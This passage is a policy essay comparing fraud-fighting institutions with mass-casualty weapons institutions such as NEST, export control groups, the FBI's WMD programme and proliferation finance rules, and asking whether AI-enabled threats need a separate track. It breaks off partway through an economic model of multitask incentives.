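# Separate institutional tracks for everyday crime and mass-casualty threats, and whether AI needs them

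## What the two tracks are and how they differ

States deal with crime and with weapons of mass destruction through two largely different sets of institutions. The everyday track handles frequent harms, each of limited size. It includes local police, bank fraud teams, consumer protection offices, and the teams at online platforms that remove scams and abuse. The main task of the mass-casualty track is to prevent rare attacks that could kill very many people. It includes intelligence services, the authorities that license sensitive exports, and specialised units for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies.

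### A fraud team and a nuclear search team

A bank's fraud team is a clear example of the everyday track, and the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), a US Energy Department unit that searches for nuclear devices and helps disarm them, is a clear example of the mass-casualty track. The two tracks differ in how often the harm occurs, how much loss people tolerate, how the institution learns, who holds the expertise, and how secret the work is.

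British banks and card issuers confirmed 4.06 million cases of payment fraud in 2025, about eight a minute, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from the trade body UK Finance. (Each case is one defrauded card or account, so one victim can have several cases.) No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, and most of the threats that the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) evaluates are hoaxes. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, counted more than 100 extortion threats and incidents that the team evaluated in those years, about a dozen of which led to a deployment. Larson (2012), in *Don't Mess with the NEST*, a talk from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, counted over 350 nuclear extortion threats since 1970, virtually all of them hoaxes. A letter sent in Orlando in 1970 included a drawing of a bomb that an expert found roughly accurate.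 City officials had begun to assemble $1 million in cash before the police traced the letter to a 14-year-old boy.

The attacks are rare, but NEST still has a deployment or a question from a local responder roughly every week, its head said in WGCU's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024). One call-out was for a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park, left by a patient who had a medical isotope in their body and had not found a toilet in time.

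Thieves took £1.28 billion from British accounts in 2025. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, meaning payments that the account holder never approved, and society tolerates the rest. The average card loss was £158, and banks refund almost all card cases. UK Finance gives a ratio of card fraud to card turnover of 0.057, evidently a percentage, or about 6p for every £100 spent. Losses are larger, at roughly £2,300 a case, when scams trick people into sending the money themselves, and refunds are less certain. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms firms to carry more of the burden, but it does not suggest suspending card payments until the thefts stop. If, purely as an illustration, authorities stopped only 70 per cent of nuclear attacks, three out of ten bombs would go off. No refund scheme could make that tolerable, so the only sensible target is to stop every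 one.

Fraud teams can tolerate individual losses while they learn which defences work. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, partly because banks introduced one-time passcodes and stricter identity checks. Criminals responded by talking customers into revealing the passcodes and by committing more thefts of smaller amounts. Banks could see this in their own figures within a year or so, and they will be able to tell whether the next fix works from another four million cases.

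A nuclear search team has no such stream of failures to study. The United States got its most useful lesson from a hoax in 1974, when an extortionist demanded $200,000 and threatened to destroy Boston. According to a 2023 history in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and the searchers lacked the power drills they needed to fit radiation detectors into hired vans. The government set up NEST within months. The team has since relied heavily on exercises, which have a weakness because the organisation being tested also helps to set the test. In October 1994 some 850 people went to New Orleans to look for devices hidden there by a fictional terrorist group. The official write-up was favourable, but the admiral responsible for NEST questioned the exercise's integrity and credibility and asked for a full review of the programme, Richelson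 reports.

Such a team can also learn from similar incidents outside its mission. In 1980 an extortionist left nearly half a ton of dynamite in a Nevada casino, inside a box full of booby traps. Technicians had evacuated the building before the bomb exploded as they tried to disable it. NEST's leaders imagined a nuclear device with the same defences, and the team added sophisticated conventional bombs to its mission. Most of its work, though, has to happen before any incident. During the 2026 football World Cup its staff monitored for radiation in 11 US host cities, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026), an account by the agency that runs the team. FAS's *A History of NEST* compares the team to insurance that its owner may never need.

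Expertise in fraud is widespread and fairly easy to teach. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to spot signs that a customer is being defrauded and then call the police. They made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, which led to 136 arrests. Only a few places, chiefly the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, have people who know how to take apart an improvised nuclear device. Specialists on the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) have traditionally kept ordinary jobs at these laboratories, in fields such as weapons design or radiation health, and left them for exercises and emergencies. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), which now governs the team, continues this arrangement by requiring each participating laboratory to find, train and maintain its own responders. A police force could not recruit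 these people on the open market, and would have little for them to do between alarms.

The two tracks differ just as sharply in openness. UK Finance publishes losses by type of scam, and its members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025. The US government did not acknowledge that NEST existed until 1977, and it classifies almost everything the team does about nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism. But officials disclosed the team's existence because it could not search an American city without the local police and political authorities.

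### CBRN, "mass-casualty" and the law

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons, materials or threats. A radiological device, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material, while a nuclear device releases the energy of a chain reaction. A "mass-casualty" attack is a single attack that kills or injures very many people, whatever the means. The two categories only partly overlap. A poisoned drink is a chemical weapon that may kill one person, and the hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed thousands without any CBRN material.

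There is also no agreed number at which casualties become "mass". *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes the US military definition, which covers CBRN weapons capable of "causing mass casualties" but gives no figure.

The nearest legal phrase is "weapon of mass destruction", and in American criminal law it is a poor guide to scale. Section 2332a of Title 18 makes it a crime to use, threaten to use, or conspire to use such a weapon. The penalty can be life imprisonment, or death if someone dies, under the U.S. Code (2020). The definition, which FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2332a* reproduces, has four parts:

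- any "destructive device" within the meaning of section 921 of the same title
- a weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through poisonous chemicals
- a weapon involving a biological agent, a toxin, or a vector (an organism that carries disease)
- a weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life

Section 921 lists bombs, grenades, and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant. A single hand grenade meets the definition, which sets no minimum number of victims. Prosecutors used the statute against the surviving suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Q&A on the News*.

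Another American statute, *50 USC Sec. 2302* (2007), is part of a chapter on defence against weapons of mass destruction. Its definition requires the intent or capability to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" and leaves out explosives, so a grenade that is a weapon of mass destruction under Title 18 is not one under Title 50. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, found more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing, most of them variations on five. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the variety to departments' different missions, which seems right, since a prosecutor wants a severe charge for anyone who plants a bomb, while a defence planner wants a short list of weapons to prepare for.

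The WMD label can even move a whole category of everyday crime into the mass-casualty track. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register), which applies the label to illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals. He instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security to use intelligence on weapons of mass destruction against fentanyl smuggling. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* objects that plots with such weapons are very rare while fentanyl dealing is ubiquitous, and warns that a trend of such designations could dilute controls on real CBRN weapons.

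The order rests partly on the hundreds of thousands of Americans fentanyl has killed, but those deaths came mostly from individual overdoses, supplied through many separate sales. When assigning a threat to a track, the number of people a single attack could kill matters more than the yearly death toll. By that measure, street dealing in fentanyl belongs with everyday crime, while a deliberate release of the drug into a crowded building belongs with mass-casualty threats.

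### Five meanings of "separate"

The two tracks can have separate agencies, separate units within one agency, or separate laws, budgets or data. A government can choose any of these without the others, and existing institutions combine them in various ways.

| What is separate | Example | What stays joined |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The US Energy Department, not a police force, runs NEST. | The FBI leads the response to a nuclear threat inside the country. |
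| Unit | The FBI has a directorate for weapons of mass destruction. | The same bureau investigates fraud and other federal crime. |
| Law | Section 2332a has its own offences and penalties. | The section also covers ordinary bombs and grenades. |
| Budget | British banks pay for a police unit that pursues payment fraud. | The unit works within ordinary policing, with the City of London and Metropolitan forces. |
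| Data | The US government classifies NEST's work on nuclear terrorism. | Police, fire and customs officers send radiation readings to laboratory staff on call. |

The everyday track also uses separate funding and specialist staff, which are ordinary administrative tools. One example is the British unit in the table, the Dedicated Card and Payment Crime Unit, whose work is unrelated to mass casualties.

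The five also differ in how hard they are to create. NEST began with a memorandum from a general at the Atomic Energy Commission in November 1974, and Congress learned of the team only three years later. A new criminal offence or surveillance power requires legislation. A proposal for "a separate track" may mean anything from a dozen people with their own budget line to a new agency with its own statute, and the arguments for one may not apply to the other.

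Four kinds of organization appear across the two tracks. Police forces investigate crimes and make arrests. Domestic intelligence services gather information on people who may be planning attacks, often before anyone has committed a crime. In the United States, the FBI does both this work and policing. Customs and licensing authorities check goods at the border and decide who may send sensitive items abroad. Platform safety teams at private companies look for misuse of their company's service and close accounts.

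### AI resilience and the question of a separate track

General-purpose AI complicates this arrangement because the same product can help both a swindler and a would-be poisoner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes criminals using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. It also says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

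AI resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harms from AI, beyond the safeguards in the models themselves, which sometimes fail. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, resisting means making a shock less likely or less severe before it comes, and absorbing means keeping vital functions going while it lasts. Recovering means restoring normal life afterwards, and adapting means changing institutions so that the next shock does less damage.

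The measures they list for the two kinds of threat are very different. Against biological and chemical attack, they list screening of synthetic DNA orders, early detection networks and contact tracing, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and stronger international rules. They list media literacy, software that detects synthetic content, correction notices, and legal liability for AI-made fakes and related crime. They present a few measures, such as outside audits and incident response protocols, as useful against many risks.

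Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, judge current efforts "uneven and largely untested". They consider protocols for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature, while the detection of AI-generated content is still at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness against harms from AI, and their examples came from precedents that did not involve AI.

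They also make no policy recommendations, so the choice of institutions remains open. The question is whether a society preparing for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) needs a dedicated track for rare AI-enabled attacks that could kill very many people, separate from the institutions that deal with AI-enabled fraud and abuse. If so, the track's designers must decide which agencies, units, laws, budgets and data to separate, and how a warning first noticed by a fraud team or on a platform will reach the people who can act on it.

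## How weapons of mass destruction got institutions of their own

Governments built the mass-casualty track piece by piece, adding most of its parts after something had gone wrong: India's 1974 nuclear test, the Boston hoax that same year, gas attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the 2001 anthrax letters, and the discovery that a Pakistani metallurgist was selling the means to enrich uranium.

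Nuclear expertise was separated before all of these, for reasons that had nothing to do with crime. In 1946 the US Congress placed nuclear weapons work under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made information about weapon design secret by default, no matter who produced it. From then on, the people who understood such weapons worked in a few closed laboratories. When the threat to Boston came in 1974, they were the only experts the government could send.

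### Export controls and the supplier groups

Export controls reach further into ordinary business than any other part of the track. A government lists sensitive goods, software and know-how, and anyone sending a listed item abroad must first get a licence. Many listed items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. One country's controls do little good if a buyer who is refused a pump in Germany can get the same one from Japan, so exporting countries formed groups to agree on common lists and tell each other about refusals.

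India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London the following year, and in 1978 they published guidelines for goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and their fuel. These goods make up the Trigger List, so called because exporting one triggers international inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had equipped a secret weapons programme with many dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover, and in 1992 the group added a separate list for those. The group's 48 member states coordinate voluntarily, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification.

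The Australia Group does the same job for chemical and biological weapons. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, traces it to a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, which revealed that precursor chemicals and equipment had come from several Western states. Fifteen participants founded the group in 1985, and at first it covered only chemicals. Governments tightened the controls a few years later, after it emerged that a network of Western suppliers was helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. They added biological weapons in 1991, and later manufacturing equipment and provisions against terrorists. The group now consists of 42 states and the European Union. It keeps five lists, for chemical precursors, chemical plant and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens.

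Neither group rests on a treaty. Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and runs its small secretariat from the foreign ministry in Canberra. Members decide by consensus, usually at one annual meeting and one smaller gathering in between. A WTO document sets out the criteria for joining, which include a working licensing system, penalties the country is willing to enforce, and a channel for notifying others of refusals.

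Critics complain that export control groups take too long to control new technology. *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that in 2024 the United States followed an Australia Group decision and put export controls on machines that automatically make peptides (short chains of amino acids). Laboratories had used such machines for decades. Brockmann is more forgiving, and notes that governments may hesitate because a list entry needs fixed technical parameters, which are hard to set while a technology is still changing. He also says that the Australia Group has reached agreement more consistently than the other export control groups. It is the only one without Russia as a member, which has probably helped since 2022.

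### A machine tool on its way to a buyer

A hypothetical sale shows how the controls work. A British manufacturer wants to export a five-axis milling machine, a computer-controlled cutter that can shape metal from almost any angle. The buyer, a foreign engineering firm, says it makes turbine blades, but the machine could also cut precision parts for a nuclear weapon.

The manufacturer must first check whether the machine is on the control list. Britain has one national list, the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025). A code letter beneath an entry shows which international agreement the entry came from: A for the Australia Group, N for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, T for the Trigger List. Machine tools fall under N. A milling machine is on the list if, for instance, five or more of its axes can move together under computer control, or if it can position the tool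 to within six micrometres.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) even specifies how to measure a machine's accuracy. The machine and the measuring equipment must be kept at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test, and the equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine is expected to be. The same rules apply to second-hand machines. An American competitor would probably face the same controls, since most of the corresponding entries in the US Export Administration Regulations match the group's list.

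The list sets limits in micrometres so that an export manager who knows nothing about warheads can tell from a machine's data sheet whether it needs a licence. Weapons specialists have to put their knowledge into the list only once, and thousands of companies can then apply it without them.

The manufacturer next applies to the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing authority. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, officials should consider whether the buyer's country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections of all its nuclear facilities, whether the machine suits its stated use, and whether that use makes sense for this buyer. For example, a maker of turbine blades could reasonably order a five-axis machine, but an order from a dairy would be odd. Other factors that count against the buyer are a record of secret purchasing, an earlier licence refusal,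 a previous diversion of goods, and a risk that the machine will be re-exported from a country with weak export controls. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology* explains that the unit would assess a reactor component on the Trigger List together with a specialist team in the energy department.

Before approving the sale, the government should obtain a signed statement from the buyer saying what the machine is for and where it will stand. The buyer must also explicitly assure the government that neither the machine nor any copy of it will be used in a nuclear explosive programme or in a nuclear facility outside international inspection. If the destination country does not follow the guidelines, Britain should secure the right to approve or refuse any re-export of the machine. A dishonest buyer can sign all of this, but the statement gives officials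 an address to check and a specific claim to test, and a false statement may later help a prosecutor.

The licence also covers the minimum know-how for installing, running and repairing the machine. Further technical data or training would need separate approval. The controls do not apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research, so an engineer may publish a paper on precision cutting, and the buyer may read it.

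Now suppose the buyer orders a cheaper machine that falls just short of the thresholds, which the manufacturer could normally ship without a licence. A catch-all control closes part of this gap by extending licensing to unlisted items when the exporter knows or is told of a weapons use. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to adopt such a rule at their 2004 meeting in Gothenburg, according to the group's *Are there provisions to control items that are not listed*. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), an exporter needs permission if the authorities have said that the goods may be for a weapons programme. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

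A catch-all control therefore works only as well as the information behind it. Usually an intelligence officer would have to hear that the turbine-blade firm is a front and tell the licensing officials. They would then have to warn the manufacturer, possibly without explaining how they know.

If the government refuses a licence, it notifies its partners so that the buyer cannot simply turn to another supplier. Under the Australia Group's "no undercut" policy, a member must consult the government that refused before approving an essentially identical export, though it may still go ahead afterwards. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and the same recipient. Refusals can also count against a whole country. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should be especially cautious about selling the most sensitive nuclear technology to a state with companies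 or institutes that more than one member has refused to supply.

In the Australia Group, the duty to consult does not apply to refusals under a catch-all control, which members are only encouraged to share. If Britain blocked the sale of an unlisted fermenter because of secret intelligence, another member could sell the same buyer a similar one without consulting Britain. I expect a careful buyer to look for this weakness, because buying equipment just below the thresholds avoids both the list and the strongest rule on refusals.

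### The Khan network

Export controls also fail when the goods come from a country that has none, and Abdul Qadeer Khan built a business that relied on such countries. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and ran the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs. At first he bought parts for Pakistan, but later he and his partners sold equipment and designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

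B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, managed much of the trade. For the Libyan order he used a precision-engineering factory in Malaysia, which made thousands of centrifuge components to the network's drawings. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010 and did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The factory's managers said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

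American and British intelligence officers, who had sources inside the network, caught what the licensing system had missed. They followed a consignment from Malaysia to Dubai and onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. In October 2003 the ship's owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto. Inspectors opened containers listed on the manifest as used machine parts and found centrifuge components bound for Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

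The operation was a success for secret intelligence, but it came after Iran and North Korea had obtained their centrifuge technology. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 and again in 1986 not to arrest Khan, so that the agency could keep watching him. Prosecutors also ran into trouble in 2007, when the Swiss government ordered the destruction of files on three Swiss engineers in the network, partly because the files contained weapon designs. One of the three said he had worked for the CIA. The engineers reached a plea deal in 2012 and served no further time in prison.

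The affair also showed how little law there was outside the supplier groups. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. President George W. Bush had called for such a resolution the previous September, before the seizure at Taranto, and Khan's exposure made it much easier to argue for. The resolution requires every state to pass laws barring non-state actors, meaning people and groups who act without a government's lawful authority, from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to secure related materials and maintain border and export controls.

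Resolution 1540 thus made the practices of a few dozen exporting countries a duty for all UN members, including Malaysia. It doesn't provide a model law or set a penalty for countries that do little. A committee, whose mandate runs until 2032, collects national reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it.

### Emergency teams and the FBI's directorate

Intelligence and export controls are meant to keep weapons out of an attacker's hands, and specialised units prepare in case these measures fail. The best-known American example, the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, grew out of the Boston hoax, but regional teams from the nuclear agencies had been helping local authorities with radiation accidents since the late 1950s. Much of their work has involved lost industrial sources and damaged shipments. The support team's weapons specialists work with FBI and military bomb technicians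 to disable devices. One of the team's first large deployments followed an accident in January 1978, when a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. American scientists spent weeks helping the Canadians find radioactive debris in the snow.

Chemical and biological weapons received this kind of attention in the United States only after March 1995, when members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Congress passed the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act on 23 September 1996. The narrower Title 50 definition of such weapons comes from this law.

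Much of the effort under one of the founding laws of the American mass-casualty track went to everyday institutions. Its main domestic programme trained police officers, firefighters and medical staff in the country's largest cities. Local crews would reach a gassed station within minutes, hours before a specialist from a distant laboratory.

The law also named the FBI among the agencies responsible for this work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, the bureau decided it needed its own programme for such weapons. In 2005 its director, Robert Mueller, asked the new National Security Branch to design one, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate opened in July 2006, according to the FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The directorate put prevention, preparedness, investigations and operational response under one management. It later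 became a national programme, which gave it full oversight of this work and let it lead staff in the field.

Agents in the field offices served as the directorate's coordinators, and part of their job was to build early-warning contacts, or "tripwires", in industry and universities. An older edition of the FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page describes how the directorate also placed its own people in other divisions and drew on those divisions' tactical and technical skills.

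The directorate's caseload also overlapped with ordinary crime. In late 2018 its web page linked to news of a felon in Sitka, Alaska, who had built a pipe bomb, and of a North Carolina man who had tried to obtain radioactive material for a contract killing. Both cases met or came close to meeting the broad legal definition of weapons of mass destruction, but neither threatened a city.

HSToday's *Susan Ferensic Named Assistant Director of FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate* reported that the directorate had its own assistant director when Christopher Wray led the FBI. It has since lost that rank. The FBI's March 2026 budget request lists no directorate for these weapons among its headquarters divisions and places a Weapons of Mass Destruction Program inside the Counterterrorism Division (FBI, 2026). The programme still combines investigators, intelligence analysts and technical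 experts, so the change may matter less to the staff than to whoever has to argue for their budget. The Department of Homeland Security has gone further and dispersed its own weapons office, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026).

The attacks these units prepared for have not come in the form planners feared. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Hummel, 2026) reports that since 2001 terrorists have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. The precautions may have worked, or mass-casualty attacks may always have been harder to carry out than officials assumed, and the record of attacks alone is not enough to tell which.

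### Smuggled uranium and the police

Although the track has its own lists, spies and laboratories, it still depends on ordinary policing, most clearly when nuclear material is already in transit. In December 1994 Czech police acting on an anonymous tip found about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague. In May 1999 a Bulgarian customs officer searched a car at the Danube crossing near Ruse and found a small quantity of the same material in a lead container. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California later spent months analysing it for clues to its origin. That work required specialists, but they had a sample to analyse only because a customs officer had searched the car.

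The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear facilities, keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. Thirty-four of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents in 2025, compared with 147 in 2024 and a long-term average of about 180 a year. The agency attributes the increase to late reports of earlier incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

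Few of these incidents have anything to do with a weapon. Nuclear Engineering International gives this breakdown of the 4,626 incidents that states reported from 1993 to 2025:

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Only three of the 147 incidents in 2024 likely involved trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025). Many of the rest resulted from poor control of radioactive material, such as a source that ends up in a scrapyard and contaminates a batch of recycled metal. Thieves often take a device because they think it is valuable as scrap. About 400 of the 730 recorded thefts and attempted thefts happened during authorised transport, and in most of those cases the material is still missing.

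Even the deliberate trade is mostly amateurish. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that most traffickers plan badly and lack technical skill, and that their main motive, where known, is money. Seizures of potentially weapons-usable material have usually involved grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994. Some sellers commit ordinary fraud by passing off harmless material as radioactive. But over the past decade a few cases have involved better-organised groups with a history of nuclear trafficking or other crime.

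Nobody knows how many smuggled sales go through, and the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* cannot show it, because states report voluntarily. A country with good detectors and honest officials may report more incidents than one where smugglers pass freely. The database also classes a large group of incidents as undetermined because the reporting state supplied too little information to judge intent. The published totals do not show who made each find, so cases like Prague and Ruse are better evidence of the role of police and customs than the annual count.

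Only participating states have full access to the database. Interpol and the World Customs Organization, which serve the officers most likely to stop a smuggler, have limited access. The Australia Group brings the two sides closer together through a forum called the Enforcement Exchange, where customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers from its member states go through real cases of illegal purchasing.

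### Banks and the money for weapons

Weapons programmes also need to pay their suppliers, and governments try to block those payments through the defences banks already have against financial crime. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, began in 1989 with rules against laundering drug money. In 2012 it added proliferation finance, meaning money for the spread of weapons of mass destruction, to its standards. Countries must freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has sanctioned for their part in it. Since a 2020 rule change, banks and cryptocurrency firms must also assess how such customers might use their services to evade the sanctions, and take precautions.

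A bank mostly does this with the staff and software it already uses against money laundering. It checks customers' names against the sanctions lists and reports suspicious transactions to the authorities. Investigators of proliferation finance rely on these reports to open cases, according to FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). They look for methods also used in other financial crime, such as middlemen, shell companies that hide their owners, and cryptocurrency. A compliance officer who sees a strange payment from a trading company may not know whether a tax evader or a centrifuge buyer is behind it.

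The money for a weapons programme sometimes comes from crime that a fraud team would handle. North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025, and FATF counts such thefts among the ways the country funds its weapons programme. North Korea also earns money from IT workers abroad.

The results are poor. By April 2025, only 16 per cent of the countries assessed had shown high or substantial effectiveness in applying the UN's financial sanctions on proliferation. The figure was 45 per cent for FATF's 38 members and 10 per cent for the 156 members of its regional partner bodies. Laws and regulations also fell short, with only 13 per cent of countries complying fully with the rule on freezing assets and 46 per cent complying only partially or not at all.

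These grades come from a round of evaluations that began in 2014, so some are years out of date. They measure how well a country applies sanctions, and FATF has no agreed estimate of how much money reaches weapons programmes. Still, a critic could fairly conclude that banks busy with fraud and laundering give too little attention to proliferation. A separate monitoring system would have to watch the same accounts and payments, so it is harder to see how it would help. More specialists to train the banks and follow up their reports would be a cheaper remedy.

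### What was separate and what was shared

Governments kept the scarce expertise apart. Weapons scientists stayed in their laboratories, and small groups of specialists wrote the control lists. Governments also had some special legal powers, such as blocking the export of an otherwise unrestricted machine because of its suspected use. Intelligence services could follow a shipment across several countries for months, which few police forces have the money or the authority to do.

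Border posts, banks and local police continued to deal with both everyday crime and weapons of mass destruction. Uranium smugglers use the same crossings as cigarette smugglers, and no country can post a physicist at every one. Customs officers therefore need radiation detectors, enough training to take an alarm seriously, and the phone number of someone who can identify the material.

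## Deciding whether a threat needs its own track

Governments mostly gave weapons of mass destruction their own institutions after a scare. A planner who wants to decide before the next one can ask five questions:

- Would a single failure be intolerable?
- Do failures happen too seldom for anyone to learn from them?
- Would frequent cases crowd out work on the rare one?
- Does the work need scarce or secret expertise?
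- Is there a chokepoint, such as a material every attacker needs, that officials could control?

Each question has a good objection, and a yes to one of them may justify something much smaller than a new agency.

### A million frauds and one attack

In an invented example, a country suffers a million frauds a year at an average of $500 each, for a total of $500 million. It also faces an attack that would kill 100,000 people and that happens once in 200 years on average. If society values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $1 trillion, or an average of $5 billion a year. The country will probably go a whole human lifetime without such an attack, yet the attack's expected annual cost is ten times that of fraud. The deaths would also be irreversible, whereas stolen money can be refunded.

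The weak point is the frequency of attacks, which nobody has measured. If an attack happens once in 2,000 years, the expected loss drops to $500 million a year, the same as the loss from fraud. An official who wants a bigger unit can describe a worse attack or assume a shorter interval, and nobody will have the data to prove them wrong.

A large expected loss also doesn't prove that a new institution would reduce it. In the example, a $100 million programme against fraud pays for itself if it prevents a fifth of all fraud, and banks could check whether it did. The same sum spent against the attack pays for itself if it makes the attack 2 per cent less likely, which would lengthen the average interval between attacks from 200 years to 204. The required reduction is much smaller, but no one could ever observe whether the programme had achieved it.

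### Five quiet years

Suppose the government reviews its programme after five years. The table shows what the reviewers would probably see at three invented attack frequencies, assuming the chance of an attack is the same every year, regardless of what happened in other years.

| Average interval between attacks | Expected loss per year | Chance of no attack in 5 years | Chance of no attack in 25 years |
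|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 years | $100 billion | 59% | 7% |
| 200 years | $5 billion | 97.5% | 88% |
| 2,000 years | $500 million | 99.8% | 99% |

If an attack happens about once in 200 years, the heads of an excellent unit and a useless one would nearly always report the same record of no attacks. Five years without an attack would also reveal little about how often attacks happen. A reviewer who initially thought intervals of 200 and 2,000 years were equally likely would still give the shorter interval a probability of 49.4 per cent.

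This is a reason to worry about leaving the work with people who learn from their losses, as fraud teams do. But a separate unit would have no more attacks to learn from, and its skills may decline without anyone noticing. Fraud investigators who occasionally look at a rare threat at least keep in practice by working on other cases.

This reason justifies a dedicated unit only if the unit studies events short of a catastrophe, such as thefts, failed attempts and small attacks, which can be very informative. For example, the cult that attacked the Tokyo underground in March 1995 had tested its nerve gas on a residential district of another Japanese city nine months earlier.

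### When only one task counts

The crowding-out argument has a formal version in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who therefore drills basic skills and neglects curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

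In a police version of the model, a chief employs one investigator, who puts effort t₁ into fraud and t₂ into rare threats. The chief can count solved frauds, with some error, but cannot measure work on rare threats. The investigator receives a fixed salary plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured fraud work. The personal burden of working, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on total effort. Up to a point the investigator likes the job and will work without any reward, and beyond that point each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last.

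An extra hour on fraud now earns α, while an equally tiring hour on rare threats earns nothing. If α is positive, the investigator therefore spends no time on rare threats (t₂ = 0). The investigator will do both jobs only if they pay the same. Nobody can measure work on rare threats, so the chief cannot reward it, and the reward for fraud must also be zero. If the public badly needs some work on rare threats, the chief does best to pay a flat salary and ask the investigator to divide the time sensibly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even for a worker who does not mind risk.

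Real tasks are seldom such perfect substitutes. For the general case, in which the worker still does some of each, the best reward for the measured task is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the public of a little more effort on fraud, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on rare threats. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. The denominator lowers the reward when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²).

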